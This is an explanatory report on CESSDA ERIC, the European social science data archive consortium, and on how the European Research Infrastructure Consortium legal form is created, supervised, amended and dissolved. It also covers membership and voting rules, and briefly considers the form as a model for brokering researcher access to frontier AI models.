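# CESSDA ERIC and the European Research Infrastructure Consortium as a legal form for shared data and AI model access

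## What CESSDA is and why it needed a legal form

CESSDA ERIC, the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives, is an international organisation with its seat in Bergen, Norway. It links national archives of surveys and other social science data across Europe, so that a researcher in one country can find and use data from another. In January 2026 it had 23 member countries, according to *Highlights from last year's collaborations with CESSDA* (2026) by DANS, the Dutch archive in the network. It had 459,000 registered users in 2024 (CESSDA, *Newsletter*, 2026).

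The "ERIC" in CESSDA ERIC stands for European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal entity whose members are states and intergovernmental organisations. The European Commission creates each ERIC by a decision under Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009, amended in 2013 (the ERIC Regulation). Because that regulation already applies throughout the EU, the founding countries can agree on statutes, which are the consortium's founding rules, and apply to the Commission instead of negotiating and ratifying their own treaty.

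CESSDA ERIC is a hub, a central organisation in Bergen that its members govern and fund together. Under Article 2 of its statutes, it "shall not operate its own data archives". Each member instead designates a national archive as its Service Provider, the institution that does CESSDA's work in that country. Under Article 3, the member must fund that archive with national money, on top of the fee it pays towards the hub. Germany, for example, pays for the German archive, and there is no common budget for keeping the national archives open.

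Such an arrangement may be useful well outside the social sciences. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are usually held by private companies. Outside researchers who want to study such a model more closely than the public product allows need the company's consent, and each company sets its own terms. An access broker would vet researchers, agree terms with the developers and arrange the access. The researchers live in many countries and the developers are based in few, so if the broker belonged to a single government, other countries would depend on that government's goodwill. An organisation founded by treaty, such as the physics laboratory CERN, would give every country legal standing, but governments can take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and a frontier model does not stay at the frontier that long. It is therefore worth examining the legal form that CESSDA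 has used since 2017, which lets states share access across borders without a new treaty.

### The work of a data archive

German researchers conduct ALLBUS, the German General Social Survey, every two years. Interviewers put the same questionnaire to a sample of the population, and the answers form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Most of the cells contain a number. Records of this kind, on individual people, households or firms, are called microdata, as opposed to the published totals and averages that statisticians calculate from them. The people who designed the survey will use some of the columns in their articles, but anyone else who wants to use the rest depends on an archive.

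ALLBUS is archived in Cologne, where the Central Archive for Empirical Social Research opened in 1960. The archive is now part of GESIS, the German Service Provider. The survey's makers deposit the data file, and archive staff check it, correct errors and write the documentation. The core of the documentation is a codebook, which gives the wording of each question and the meaning of each number in each column. Without it, a researcher could not tell what a "2" in column 47 means. Staff also describe the study as a whole (its topic, country, year and sampling method) so that it can appear in a catalogue. Such descriptions are metadata, or data about data, and they can be shared even when the microdata cannot.

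Preservation is the part of the archives' work that users notice least. In the 1960s the archives kept their files on punched cards and large magnetic tapes. The chair of CESSDA's General Assembly recalled in the *Annual Report 2019* (2020) that users looked through a printed inventory and ordered by telephone or letter, and the archive posted the tape. Hardly any university could read such a tape now, but several archives still supply data from the 1950s and 1960s because their staff copied the files to new media and formats each time the old ones went out of use.

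In late 1995 the Cologne archive telephoned German social researchers who had ordered data from it and asked how they had used the data. *Facilitating Access to Comparative Data* (Mochmann and Gräf, 1996) reports the 140 answers. Some 35% had reanalysed the data to answer a new research question. Another 33% had combined the data with a survey of their own, mostly to compare the current population with the same population at an earlier date, and 11% had used the data in teaching. The exact shares should not carry much weight, because the sample came from subscribers to one archive's newsletter. The comparisons over time best show why archives are needed, since nobody can go back and interview the Germans of 1980, and a researcher who wants to know what they thought depends on someone having kept the data.

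### Why researchers want data from several countries

Many questions about society involve comparing countries. For example, a sociologist might want to know whether losing a job damages trust in government more where unemployment benefits are low. A German survey alone cannot answer this, because everyone in the sample lives under the same national benefit system. The sociologist needs surveys that ask similar questions of similar samples in several countries.

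Some surveys exist for this purpose. The Eurobarometer asks the same questions across the EU, and the International Social Survey Programme covered 25 countries by the mid-1990s. But they cover only the questions their designers thought of, and for anything else a researcher has to combine national surveys that were not designed to fit together. The result, according to the *European Roadmap for Research Infrastructures* (2006), was that too much social research used one nation's data, analysed by a team from that nation for an audience at home. The roadmap came from the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI), where national governments and the Commission discuss plans for shared research facilities.

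Europe produces plenty of data, but ESFRI saw obstacles to using it across borders. National surveys use local methods and classifications, so a category of schooling or occupation in one country may have no counterpart in another. The documentation is normally only in the local language. Access restrictions differ between countries and often prevent the data from leaving the country.

Archives can address problems with classifications and documentation by agreeing on standards, and they began trying early. In May 1977 archivists from Europe and North America met at Louvain-la-Neuve in Belgium to found a worldwide federation, IFDO. Its *Minutes of the Constituent Meeting of the International Federation of Data Organizations* (1977) record a plan for assembling comparisons from existing surveys. Each archive would list its cross-national studies and its best-known national ones, and a working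 group would search the lists for surveys with similar questions. The meeting approved the idea but proposed no immediate action.

Legal restrictions are harder to deal with, because archives do not make the law. Participants at the same meeting noted that privacy legislation already constrained research considerably, and they planned a workshop on the subject for 1978. Nearly forty years later the problem remained for official microdata, much of which national statistical offices hold. An EU project called Data without Boundaries worked on it from 2011 to 2015. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, a European network for remote access to such data would need investment beyond the scope and budget of CESSDA's work plan. Giving the archives' association a better legal form does not remove this obstacle to sharing official microdata.

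Mochmann and Gräf wrote in 1996 that national demand absorbed most of the archives' capacity and left little for international work. A German archive, for example, gets its funding from Germany and serves German users first, so no one is responsible for rewriting its codebooks for a sociologist in Lisbon unless someone assigns the work. A legal form could also at least ease this simpler problem.

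### From informal network to ERIC

SSHOC's *CESSDA celebrates 50 years social science data archiving* (2026) traces the idea of a European network to 1955. A small group of archives formed the network in 1976 as an informal association for cooperation and shared expertise, according to CESSDA's newsletter. The "C" in its name stood for "Committee" in the minutes of 1977, "Council" in documents from around 2010, and later "Consortium". The members were then the archives themselves. They set up working parties and exchanged data, and the archives of Milan, Bergen and Louvain-la-Neuve shared a project on computer mapping.

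This worked for three decades, and the network grew. Shortly before 2010 it covered 21 countries, and by CESSDA's own count its archives served more than 30,000 researchers and delivered some 50,000 data collections a year. But an informal association has no legal existence apart from its members, so it cannot hire a programmer, own software or sign a contract. One of the archives has to do so in its own name, for as long as it can spare the staff. The archivists had seen similar problems in the Standing Committee on Social Science Data of the International Social Science Council. According to IFDO's minutes, that committee had struggled to keep up continuous international work without a financial base and relied on ad hoc help from individuals. CESSDA was more stable because its members included institutions, but it could not make every member maintain a common catalogue or adopt a common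 standard.

In 2006 ESFRI included the network in its roadmap of 35 projects that it thought Europe needed. ESFRI counted collections, archives and databases as research infrastructure, along with large instruments such as telescopes and lasers. It estimated that rebuilding CESSDA would cost EUR 30 million, plus EUR 6 million a year to run it. Its estimate for the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility on the same list, was EUR 1,050 million. The listing brought recognition but no construction money. ESFRI described the roadmap as a planning aid, not a priority list, and left the financing mainly to national governments. After the listing, there was still no entity that governments could jointly fund and hold to account.

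The Commission then provided EUR 2.7 million for a preparatory project, which ran from January 2008 to the middle of 2010 with 17 of the network's 20 members as partners. CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary* describes the goal as turning an "informally managed group of disparate data archives" into a broader infrastructure with legal status. The partners surveyed the gaps in skills and resources among the existing archives. They also met funders and archives from Eastern Europe and the Balkans to find out which countries might join and how much extra national money that would take. During the project, they decided that the work of managing data and supporting users would stay in the individual countries and that the new organisation would not be an archive.

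The project also produced draft statutes for an ERIC (CESSDA, 2010), when the ERIC regulation was barely a year old. The archives had been the members of the old network, but in the draft the full members are states, which may act through a body such as a research council. The states meet in a "Funders' Assembly" and are responsible for ensuring that their Service Providers follow the rules. The final statutes call that body the General Assembly and give the archives only an advisory role in governance. The archives thus gave up control of the network they had built, probably because an archive can promise its own cooperation but cannot commit its government's budget.

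The preparatory project ended on 30 June 2010 with draft statutes, but only governments could join, and none was yet bound by them. CESSDA had no legal existence until June 2013, when it became CESSDA AS, a Norwegian limited company. It was officially launched in Bergen that December. According to CESSDA's *History*, the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research was the company's sole owner, and each of the other countries took part through a memorandum of understanding with the ministry. Fifteen countries were members, and Slovakia was an observer.

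The company could do most of what the informal network could not. It had legal personality, could spend money on common projects, and began the joint software that the archives now use. But a Norwegian ministry was its sole owner, and it operated under Norwegian company law. The fourteen other governments supporting it held no shares and had only an understanding with the ministry. This seems to have caused no quarrel, and CESSDA's *Annual Report 2017* credits the ministry's support with having made the European infrastructure possible. Still, the arrangement relied on goodwill where there would normally be rules, and the ministry could have wound the company up on its own.

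CESSDA began its application to become an ERIC in April 2015, and the Commission adopted the decision on 9 June 2017. The ministry then closed the company and passed its responsibilities to the Research Council of Norway. The countries were now members of the organisation in their own right, under statutes that bind all of them and that no single member can change or cancel. The ERIC had fourteen founding members: twelve of the company's fifteen members, plus Hungary and Slovakia. Of the other three, Switzerland came in as an observer without a vote, while Finland and Lithuania were not among the founders. Finland joined in November, as did Portugal. Although an ERIC needs no treaty, eleven years passed between the roadmap and the Commission's decision, of which the application took only the last two.

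In December 2017 the hub released a test version of the CESSDA Data Catalogue, which gathers the national archives' metadata in one searchable place. The microdata stay in the national archives. If a sociologist in Lisbon finds a German survey through the catalogue, the record comes from the hub's system in Bergen, but the request for the file goes to an archive in Cologne that Germany pays for.

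## How an ERIC is created, supervised and dissolved

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009), the ERIC Regulation, sets out the rules for founding, supervising and closing an ERIC in 21 articles. Governments negotiate among themselves what the organisation will do, who pays for it and who votes. The Commission then checks the result against the regulation. The EU does not have to be a member and pays no regular contribution, although an ERIC can apply for EU grants.

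### From application to legal personality

Under Article 5, the founding countries apply to the Commission in writing, enclosing the statutes they have agreed on and a technical and scientific description of the infrastructure they want to run. The description must address the requirements of Article 4, most of which are broad. For example, the infrastructure must be necessary for European research and must significantly improve its field. A more concrete requirement is that researchers from EU member states and associated countries must have effective access to it, under rules in the statutes. Associated countries are non-EU countries, such as Norway, that pay into the EU research programme under an agreement with the EU.

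The application must also include a declaration in which the country that will host the seat recognises the ERIC as an international organisation for the purposes of value-added tax and excise duties. Without this declaration the Commission has to reject the application, so the host government can block the project for as long as the founders want the seat there. The article refers only to a "host Member State", but an associated country that joins an ERIC must give it equivalent treatment, so Norway could host CESSDA.

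Next, the Commission obtains the views of independent experts, sends the applicants the result and may invite them to complete or amend their application. Before deciding, it consults the ERIC Committee, which consists of representatives of all EU member states, including those with no plans to join. Under Article 6, the Commission sets up the ERIC if the application meets the requirements, and otherwise rejects it and explains why. On paper this is a legal check that involves no ranking of scientific projects, but a test as loose as "added value" for European research leaves the Commission considerable discretion. *Who Is ERIC?* (Moskovko, Astvaldsson and Hallonsten, 2019) asks whether practically any research collaboration could qualify.

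In practice the Commission splits the procedure into two steps, according to *Current ERIC applications*, a set of status slides from spring 2025. In step 1, experts assess a first version of the application and the Commission returns feedback. In step 2, the Commission's departments comment on the revised version, the committee gives its view and the Commission decides. The slides show that the departments' comments on DANUBIUS, a project for research on rivers and seas, went to the applicants on 7 March 2025 and that the committee's consultation closed on 7 April. The Commission set up the ERIC in June, with seven participating countries and Romania as host, according to its *DANUBIUS-RI becomes a European Research Infrastructure Consortium*.

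The Commission publishes its decision in the EU's Official Journal, with the core of the statutes annexed. Under Article 7, the ERIC has legal personality from the day the decision takes effect, and every EU member state must give it the fullest legal capacity its law grants to any legal entity. The ERIC can own buildings and intellectual property, sign contracts and go to court. Moskovko and colleagues say one of the form's main advantages is that national parliaments don't have to ratify an ERIC's creation.

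The European Commission established CESSDA ERIC through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/995* (2017). The decision took effect on 12 June 2017, three days after its adoption, and appeared in the Official Journal on 13 June, according to EU Monitor's *Implementing decision 2017/995*. It is authentic in eleven languages. Norwegian is not one of them, although CESSDA has its seat in Bergen, Norway.

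The regulation applies directly only inside the EU. Before joining an ERIC, a non-EU country must recognise the organisation's legal personality and capacity. Norway has written the regulation into its own law, but others were slow. Moskovko and colleagues report that by 2018 only Israel and Serbia had submitted the declaration that the Commission expects.

The European Parliament's *European Research Infrastructure Consortium ERIC* (2018) summarises the Commission's second review of the regulation, which found that ERICs repeatedly had trouble getting entered in national registers, even inside the EU. An ERIC needs such an entry to open a bank account or reclaim tax. So it could have full legal capacity in a country and still be unable to open an account there, because no official knew which register it belonged in.

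### How long it takes

CESSDA began its application in April 2015, so the procedure took two years and two months. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment, and the times for other ERICs vary widely. Rüffin, Cramer and Tiemann (2024), in *The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) as the New Normal?*, reconstructed many of these times from 75 public documents of 42 research infrastructures. JIV, which combines the signals of distant radio telescopes, chose the ERIC form in late 2012, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 December 2014* (2014) set it up about two years later. CERIC, a group of materials science laboratories in Central Europe, chose the form in June 2011 and became an ERIC in June 2014. CESSDA's period would be longer if it were also counted from the decision to apply rather than from the start of the application.

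The Extreme Light Infrastructure (ELI), which operates high-power lasers in the Czech Republic and Hungary, took far longer. ESFRI listed it in 2006, in the same roadmap as CESSDA, but it became an ERIC only in 2021. All the other projects in the study from that roadmap were ERICs by 2017.

More recent applications have not been faster overall. The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure entered step 2 in 2024 and received its decision on 20 January 2025, so step 2 can take about a year or less. But METROFOOD, a project on measurement in food and nutrition, completed step 1 in April 2024 and was still not on the Commission's list of ERICs in August 2026. Rüffin and colleagues estimate that the two-step application and the decision together take at least two to three years.

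They also found that the first projects moved fastest. Of the 15 infrastructures they studied from the 2006 roadmap, 13 had chosen the ERIC form within two years of the regulation's entry into force. Their organisers had taken part in the discussions that shaped the regulation and were waiting for it. Four of the five infrastructures added to the roadmap in 2008 took more than three years to get from choosing the form to the Commission's decision. Only one of six projects from the 2016 roadmap was an ERIC by April 2023.

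Rüffin and colleagues attribute this slowing to money. Later applicants could copy the statutes of earlier ones and hire people who had been through the procedure, but an ERIC commits governments for the long term, research ministries can afford only so many commitments at once, and each new project has to bargain for its place. The organisers of KM3NeT, a neutrino telescope, reported in 2019 that everyone agreed on the ERIC form and that their main difficulty was persuading the funding authorities that it was the right time.

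The regulation thus removes one cause of delay, the need to ratify a treaty, but countries must still negotiate over money. The quickest cases here, JIV and CERIC, built on existing laboratories or collaborations, so countries creating a new body from nothing might take longer.

### Changing the statutes

An ERIC has less freedom to amend its statutes than a private association does. Article 11 divides the contents of the statutes into two groups.

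| The Commission must approve a change | A change takes effect unless the Commission objects |
|---|---|
| Tasks and activities | Members, observers and conditions for joining |
| Seat and name | Members' contributions and voting rights |
| Duration and winding-up procedure | Governing bodies and how they decide |
| Liability for debts | Data policy |
| Basic principles on user access, scientific evaluation, dissemination, intellectual property, employment and procurement | Decommissioning, working languages and references to internal rules |

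A change in the left-hand column goes through the founding procedure again, with independent experts, the committee and a formal decision, and takes effect only once that decision is in force. For a change in the right-hand column, the ERIC sends the Commission the new text within ten days of adopting it. The Commission then has 60 days to object, and may do so only if the change conflicts with the regulation.

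The governments thus keep most control over the matters they usually disagree about, such as fees and votes, while the Commission protects the organisation's purpose and the terms on which researchers can use it. The members still have some freedom over access, because Article 10 requires only the basic principles of the access policy to be in the statutes. They can put the details in internal rules and change those without asking the Commission.

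For example, the first ERIC, SHARE, which surveys people aged 50 and over, moved its seat from Tilburg in the Netherlands to Munich. The European Commission approved the change of statutes by a decision of 27 May 2014.

The United Kingdom's departure from the EU raised the same issue for Instruct-ERIC, a structural biology network with its seat in Oxford. Article 8 requires an ERIC's seat to be in a member state or an associated country, and the UK was about to stop being a member state. According to Moskovko and colleagues, the Commission therefore included a clause in Instruct-ERIC's 2017 founding decision under which the seat would move to a qualifying country if the UK left, subject to any withdrawal agreement. In April 2023 the seat was still in the UK, which the Commission by then counted as an associated country.

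### Applicable law, courts and the missing immunities

Under Article 15, the founding and internal workings of an ERIC are governed first by EU law, in particular the regulation and the Commission's decisions. The law of the country where the ERIC has its seat covers what EU law leaves unregulated, and the ERIC's own statutes and internal rules come last. For CESSDA, that country is Norway. Its employment contracts in Bergen, for example, have to comply with Norwegian rules, and the members could not exempt the hub from these through the statutes.

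Disputes go to different courts depending on who is involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg hears cases between members about the ERIC, cases between a member and the ERIC, and any case to which the EU is a party. It would hear the case if the hub sued a government that had stopped paying its fee. For disputes with outsiders, such as a software supplier, the EU's general rules on jurisdiction determine the court. Where those rules do not cover the case, the law of the host country does. Non-EU members must accept the same arrangement when they join, so Norway would have to argue a dispute with CESSDA ERIC in Luxembourg, even though it has no part in running the Court of Justice.

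Under Article 7, an ERIC is an international organisation only for the purposes of the EU directive on public procurement, so it can write its own purchasing rules. The host's declaration gives it the same status for value-added tax and excise duties. The regulation grants no other privileges. Many treaty organisations have broader protection under their treaties or agreements with the host country, which commonly forbid the police to enter the premises without permission, protect the archives from seizure and shield staff from lawsuits over their official work.

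The ERIC Regulation grants no such immunities. Unless Norwegian law made an exception, a court in Norway could hear a supplier's claim against CESSDA ERIC, and police with a warrant could search its office. The lack of immunity matters little to CESSDA, because the hub holds mostly metadata, which it publishes anyway. It would matter more to an organisation that kept companies' secrets at its seat.

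A host government could probably offer more protection voluntarily, because the preamble lets member states adopt any laws that do not conflict with the regulation's scope or objectives. But the other members would have to negotiate this with the host, which might reduce the time saved by avoiding a treaty.

### Supervision and dissolution

The Commission's routine supervision is light. Article 17 requires an ERIC to send the Commission an annual report on its scientific, operational and financial affairs within six months of the end of the financial year, and to publish it. The ERIC and the member states concerned must also warn the Commission of anything that seriously threatens the ERIC's task or its compliance with the regulation.

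If the Commission has signs of a serious breach, it must ask the ERIC or its members for an explanation and give them reasonable time to respond. It may then propose a remedy. If nobody acts on the proposal, the Commission may, after consulting the committee again, repeal the decision that created the ERIC, and the ERIC then has to wind up. Disappointing research is not a ground for repeal, but a serious breach of the regulation or of "other applicable law" is, so grave violations of data protection law could presumably count.

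The regulation gives the Commission no sanction milder than repealing the decision that set up the ERIC. The Commission cannot fine an ERIC, dismiss its director or impose a budget. Repeal would hurt researchers and the governments that fund the ERIC at least as much as whoever was at fault, so the threat is probably credible only in "extreme cases", the phrase used in the regulation's preamble.

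The members can also close an ERIC themselves. Article 16 leaves the procedure to the statutes, which the Commission approved when the ERIC was founded. After the assembly of members votes to wind up, the ERIC has ten days to notify the Commission, which publishes a notice. The ERIC then settles its affairs and may transfer its activities to another legal entity. Within ten days of finishing, it notifies the Commission again, and it ceases to exist on the day the Commission publishes the second notice. An ERIC that cannot pay its debts must report this immediately, but the regulation has no insolvency procedure, so the host country's law would have to apply.

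No ERIC seems to have been dissolved, so nobody knows how well the dissolution provisions work. All 26 that existed in April 2023 were still on the Commission's list in August 2026. The form has been in use for only fifteen years, and ERICs have mostly been gaining member countries.

### Who gained from the form

Governments ran European scientific collaboration among themselves for most of the twentieth century. They founded CERN by treaty in 1954 and set up later facilities as treaty organisations or national companies. The Commission had no formal role until the 2000s. Scholars disagree on how much the ERIC changed this.

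Moskovko and colleagues see the ERIC as a move by the European Commission, a supranational body, into a field that had belonged to governments. Member states can set up an ERIC only with the Commission's authorisation, and the Commission then monitors it. The Commission has also come to fund the preparatory phase of many projects, including CESSDA's, although the regulation does not mention this role. They add that the form rests on ordinary EU legislation, which the EU can amend and could even abolish. Norway, which hosts CESSDA, is especially exposed to such changes because it has no vote in the Council of the European Union, which adopted the regulation and amended it in 2013.

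But Moskovko and colleagues also report evidence from the regulation's history that the Commission wanted to limit its own role. The Commission considered using joint undertakings, bodies of which the EU is a member and often the main funder, but rejected them because they involved it too much. Its July 2008 proposal called the new form a "European Research Infrastructure". By the time the Council adopted the regulation in June 2009, the name also included the word "Consortium", which they interpret as placing responsibility on the collaborating states. They conclude that the Commission has a more active role than ever before but means to remain an observer and facilitator.

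Rüffin and colleagues give governments more weight. They agree that the form has become normal and call it a new step in the Europeanisation of science. But when they examined how projects became ERICs, they found that ministries bargained over sites, funding and governance much as they had over the large laboratories of the twentieth century. EU grants help with preparation but do not cover an ERIC's long-term running costs, so national treasuries still decide what happens.

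The disagreement comes partly from the evidence. Moskovko and colleagues worked mainly from the regulation and its legislative history, where the Commission's powers are easy to see. Rüffin and colleagues read what projects wrote while they were trying to become ERICs, and those documents often describe ministries that were not convinced. The two groups differ on whether power lies with whoever can say no or with whoever pays. CESSDA's history fits the second view better, at least for the founding, since most of its eleven-year wait came before the application. The Commission has more influence once an ERIC exists and wants to change its tasks, its seat or its access policy.

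### The review of 2023 and the prospects for revision

The European Commission's *Third Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2023), the latest official review, counted 26 ERICs in April 2023, with at least seven more applications on the way. Total investment was around EUR 9 billion. The ERICs had 14 members on average, including observers, who have no vote. The European Social Survey had 29 participating countries, while three ERICs had five each. The European Spallation Source, the neutron facility in Sweden, cost about a thousand times as much to establish as a clinical trials network with the same legal form.

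Together, the 26 ERICs began with 232 members and observers and had 357 by 2023, an increase of 54%. CESSDA grew from 15 to 23. The Commission takes this growth as proof that the legal form is attractive. It is fair evidence, but the Commission was reviewing its own instrument, and a country that joins an existing ERIC avoids most of the work of founding one.

The same report lists many problems, starting with funding. Most ERICs are networks funded like CESSDA, whose members jointly pay only for a small central office. Joint work beyond coordination therefore depends on temporary grants, often from the EU. So do many of the programmes that give researchers access to the facilities, even though providing access is the purpose of an ERIC.

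Staffing an ERIC is difficult because national law governs employment. People who work for the same ERIC in different countries have different contracts and pensions, and moving them between sites is hard. The Commission suggested that members write common principles on employment into the statutes. It also wanted clearer guidance on commercial work. The regulation allows an ERIC "limited economic activities" closely related to its main task, but few ERICs sell services regularly, probably because they do not know where the limit lies. The tax exemptions were narrower in practice than many had hoped.

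Six years after the Commission's decision on CESSDA, national administrations still did not always know what an ERIC was. Legal and operational obstacles also made it harder for countries outside Europe to take part. The Commission thought ERICs could become the preferred legal instrument for global research infrastructures if those obstacles were removed. Its table listed only two members or observers from outside Europe and its neighbourhood, Qatar and South Africa.

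Two more ERICs followed in December 2023, and Agence Europe's *European Commission updates guidelines for supporting European Research Infrastructure Consortia* (2025) gives a total of 31 in April 2025. DANUBIUS brought the total to 32, and the Commission's list still had 32 in August 2026. In the roadmap it published in November, ESFRI (2026) accepted six of thirteen proposals for new infrastructures and described the field as entering a phase of consolidation, so growth may slow. Most ERICs had a place on an ESFRI roadmap first, although this is not a legal requirement and JIV and CERIC never had one.

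In December 2022, the Council invited the Commission to propose an initiative on how the framework might evolve. No formal proposal to revise the regulation appears to have followed, and the regulation's official record still lists the December 2013 version as current. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), from September 2025, only corrects an error in the German text. The Commission has instead used non-legislative measures, issuing updated practical guidelines for applicants and existing ERICs in April 2025.

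Pressure to change the law comes mainly from the research infrastructure community. In a January concept paper, ESFRI (2026) separated measures that need little or no legislation from long-term ones, some of which would require significant legal changes. It wants staff to move more easily between countries, national institutions to be more closely integrated into their ERICs, and funding that allows long-term planning. These aims largely address the problems identified in the 2023 review. According to CORDIS, the EU project ERIC Forum 2 is drafting a common framework for staff contracts, which ERICs could use under the current regulation.

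## Who can join and how votes are counted

Under Article 9 of the ERIC Regulation, EU member states, associated countries, other non-EU countries and intergovernmental organisations can join an ERIC. Universities, archives and companies do not qualify. A company that owns something the ERIC's users need can sign a contract with the ERIC, but it cannot vote on the budget or on who gets access. CESSDA's statutes allow the same four groups to become members or observers, though only countries have joined so far.

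Under the regulation, EU states and associated countries may join an ERIC at any time, on "fair and reasonable terms" specified in its statutes. Any other country, and any intergovernmental organisation, needs the approval of the existing members. CESSDA could therefore set conditions for Poland but not simply refuse it, whereas it could turn down Brazil.

Observers sit in the General Assembly but cannot vote. This status suits a government that wants to be involved but cannot yet commit itself. Switzerland remained an observer for six years because of Swiss law, although the Swiss archive, FORS, had worked with CESSDA from the beginning. In December 2022 the Swiss parliament adopted a legal framework that allowed full membership of ERICs, according to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *Switzerland Becomes Full Member of CESSDA ERIC*. CESSDA announced that the General Assembly had unanimously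 admitted Switzerland on 8 June 2023.

CESSDA had no observers left in January 2026. It had twelve "partner" countries, but the regulation does not mention this status, and partners have no seat in the Assembly. CESSDA's director, Wolff-Boenisch (2024), listed the partners as Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Estonia, Kosovo, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Lithuania has since become a member.

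### Who speaks for a country

The regulation lets a country act through one or more public bodies, including regions, or through private bodies with a public service mission. The country remains the member and carries the obligations. In CESSDA, ministries represent Croatia and North Macedonia, research councils represent Norway and Sweden, and the National Research Council, a research organisation, represents Italy. The United Kingdom acts through its science ministry and the Economic and Social Research Council.

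Several institutions in one country can share the work of membership. Lithuania's government endorsed membership in October 2024 and adopted a five-year plan for it, according to CESSDA (2025). The Research Council of Lithuania provides the money but has no delegate of its own in the General Assembly. The delegates come from the education ministry and from Kaunas University of Technology, which houses the Lithuanian archive.

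### The 2013 change and Norway as host

The original 2009 regulation required an ERIC to have at least three EU states as members, and the EU states together had to hold the majority of the votes. Norway could join and, as an associated country, host the seat, but it counted towards neither requirement. Norway, Iceland and Sweden could not have founded an ERIC together, because only Sweden is in the EU.

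The Council of the European Union changed both requirements in December 2013. An ERIC now needs one EU state and two other countries that are either EU states or associated countries, so those three Nordic countries would be enough. Countries outside both groups can join, but EU states and associated countries must together hold the majority of the votes. The Council amended only Article 9, so the preamble in the official consolidated text still contains the 2009 rule.

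CESSDA would probably have satisfied the old rule, since most of its founders were EU states. The change mainly affected Norway's standing. Under the 2009 rule, Norway, the host country, would have been one of the associated countries, which had to stay in the minority however many of them joined. Under the amended rule, its vote counts towards the required majority just as Germany's does. Six months before the Council adopted the amendment, the Norwegians set up the limited company that preceded the ERIC, and the application to the Commission began sixteen months after the adoption. This timing suggests that the change mattered to them but doesn't prove that they were waiting for it.

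The Council kept one safeguard for EU states. If an EU state hosts an ERIC, any proposal to amend the statutes needs the agreement of a majority of the EU states that belong to it. This rule does not apply when an associated country is the host. CESSDA has its seat in Bergen, Norway, so its EU members have no separate say over its statutes.

The European Social Survey, which interviews people in many countries every two years, became an ERIC through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22 November 2013* (2013), ten days before the Council adopted the amendment. The February 2024 version of its statutes still follows the 2009 model. It requires three EU states as members and gives the EU states the majority "at all times". If fewer than half of the members are EU states, the EU states share 51% of the votes equally, and the other members share the remaining 49%.

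The European Social Survey had 28 members, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2022-2023* (2023). If 13 of them were EU states and 15 were not, each EU state would have 51/13, or about 3.9%, of the votes, and each other country 49/15, or about 3.3%. Norway's vote would then be worth about five sixths of Sweden's. With only three EU states and 25 others, each EU state would have 17% and each other country just under 2%. If exactly 14 of the 28 members were EU states, the formula would not apply, and the EU states would hold half the votes instead of the majority that the same article requires.

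CESSDA's statutes have followed the amended rule since 2017, so they need no 51% formula.

### The bodies of CESSDA ERIC

The regulation requires every ERIC to have an assembly of members and a director or board of directors. The assembly has full decision-making powers, including over the budget, and appoints the director or board to run the organisation and represent it legally. CESSDA has a General Assembly and a single Director, and has added several advisory bodies.

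The General Assembly usually meets every six months. In 2025 it met in Bergen in June and in Vienna in November, according to CESSDA's annual report (2026). It approved the work plan for 2026 and 2027, a budget and the admission of Lithuania. Under the regulation it must also approve the annual report that the ERIC sends to the Commission. Two committees of delegates assist it, one on strategy and one on remuneration (CESSDA, *General Assembly*).

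The Director leads the hub's staff in Bergen and signs for CESSDA ERIC. The Scientific Advisory Board, made up of outside experts, and the Service Providers' Forum, made up of representatives of the national archives, advise the Director. The Forum deals with the practical side of archiving. In 2025 it discussed, among other things, who should maintain the common software, who should chair the working groups and which EU projects to join. It also discussed a proposed working group on artificial intelligence, which needed the General Assembly's approval and received it, according to CESSDA's *From new members to new frontiers* (2026).

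The Assembly sets the budget and appoints the Director, who reports to it. The advisory bodies can warn the Director but cannot veto a decision, and no body inside CESSDA can overrule the Assembly. The Commission and the Court of Justice provide outside checks.

On paper this gives the archives only an advisory role, but in practice they have more influence because their staff also sit in the General Assembly. In CESSDA's 2025 list of delegates, 12 of the 23 countries had at least one person in both the Assembly and the Forum. Serbia's only Assembly delegate came from the Serbian archive and was also its representative in the Forum. The previous chair of the Assembly, Helena Laaksonen, directed the Finnish archive. Her successor, Matthias Reiter-Pázmándy, comes from the Austrian research ministry, but the vice-chair, Vigdis Kvalheim, works for Sikt, the Norwegian Service Provider.

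The overlap brings technical knowledge into a meeting that would otherwise consist of civil servants. It also lets archivists help decide on a budget that may pay for work by their own archives. In most delegations, a representative of a ministry or research council sits beside the archivist, which reduces the risk of a conflict of interest. The European Social Survey (2024) is stricter about its chair, who must not represent any member.

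### How many votes a decision needs

Each member of CESSDA has one vote in the Assembly, whatever fee it pays. Fees depend on GDP, so Germany pays far more than Iceland.

An ordinary decision requires half of the members to be present and a majority of the votes. Some decisions, such as expelling a member, require three quarters of the members to be present and two thirds of the votes. CESSDA's June 2023 list has 22 members, which gives the following numbers if everyone present votes.

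| | Ordinary decision | Two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|
| Members who must be present | 11 | 17 |
| Votes needed if only that many come | 6 | 12 |
| Votes needed if all 22 come | 12 | 15 |

Six countries out of 22 can therefore settle an ordinary matter at a poorly attended meeting. Other ERICs have similarly low thresholds. The European Social Survey needs only a third of the votes to be present, which means ten of its 28 members, so six votes can decide there too. The statutes of CLARIN ERIC, which gives researchers access to language data, require two thirds of the votes to be present for any decision, although a member can authorise someone else to vote on its behalf.

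CESSDA requires higher attendance for two-thirds decisions. At least 17 members must attend and at least 12 must agree, so such a decision always has the support of more than half of all members.

Fewer members can block a decision by staying away than by voting against it at a full meeting. If all 22 members vote, a two-thirds decision needs 15 votes, so it takes eight opponents to block it. Six members can prevent a decision by not attending, because a meeting needs 17 members and only 16 would be left. If exactly 17 attend, six opponents are also enough, since only 11 members are left in favour and 12 are needed.

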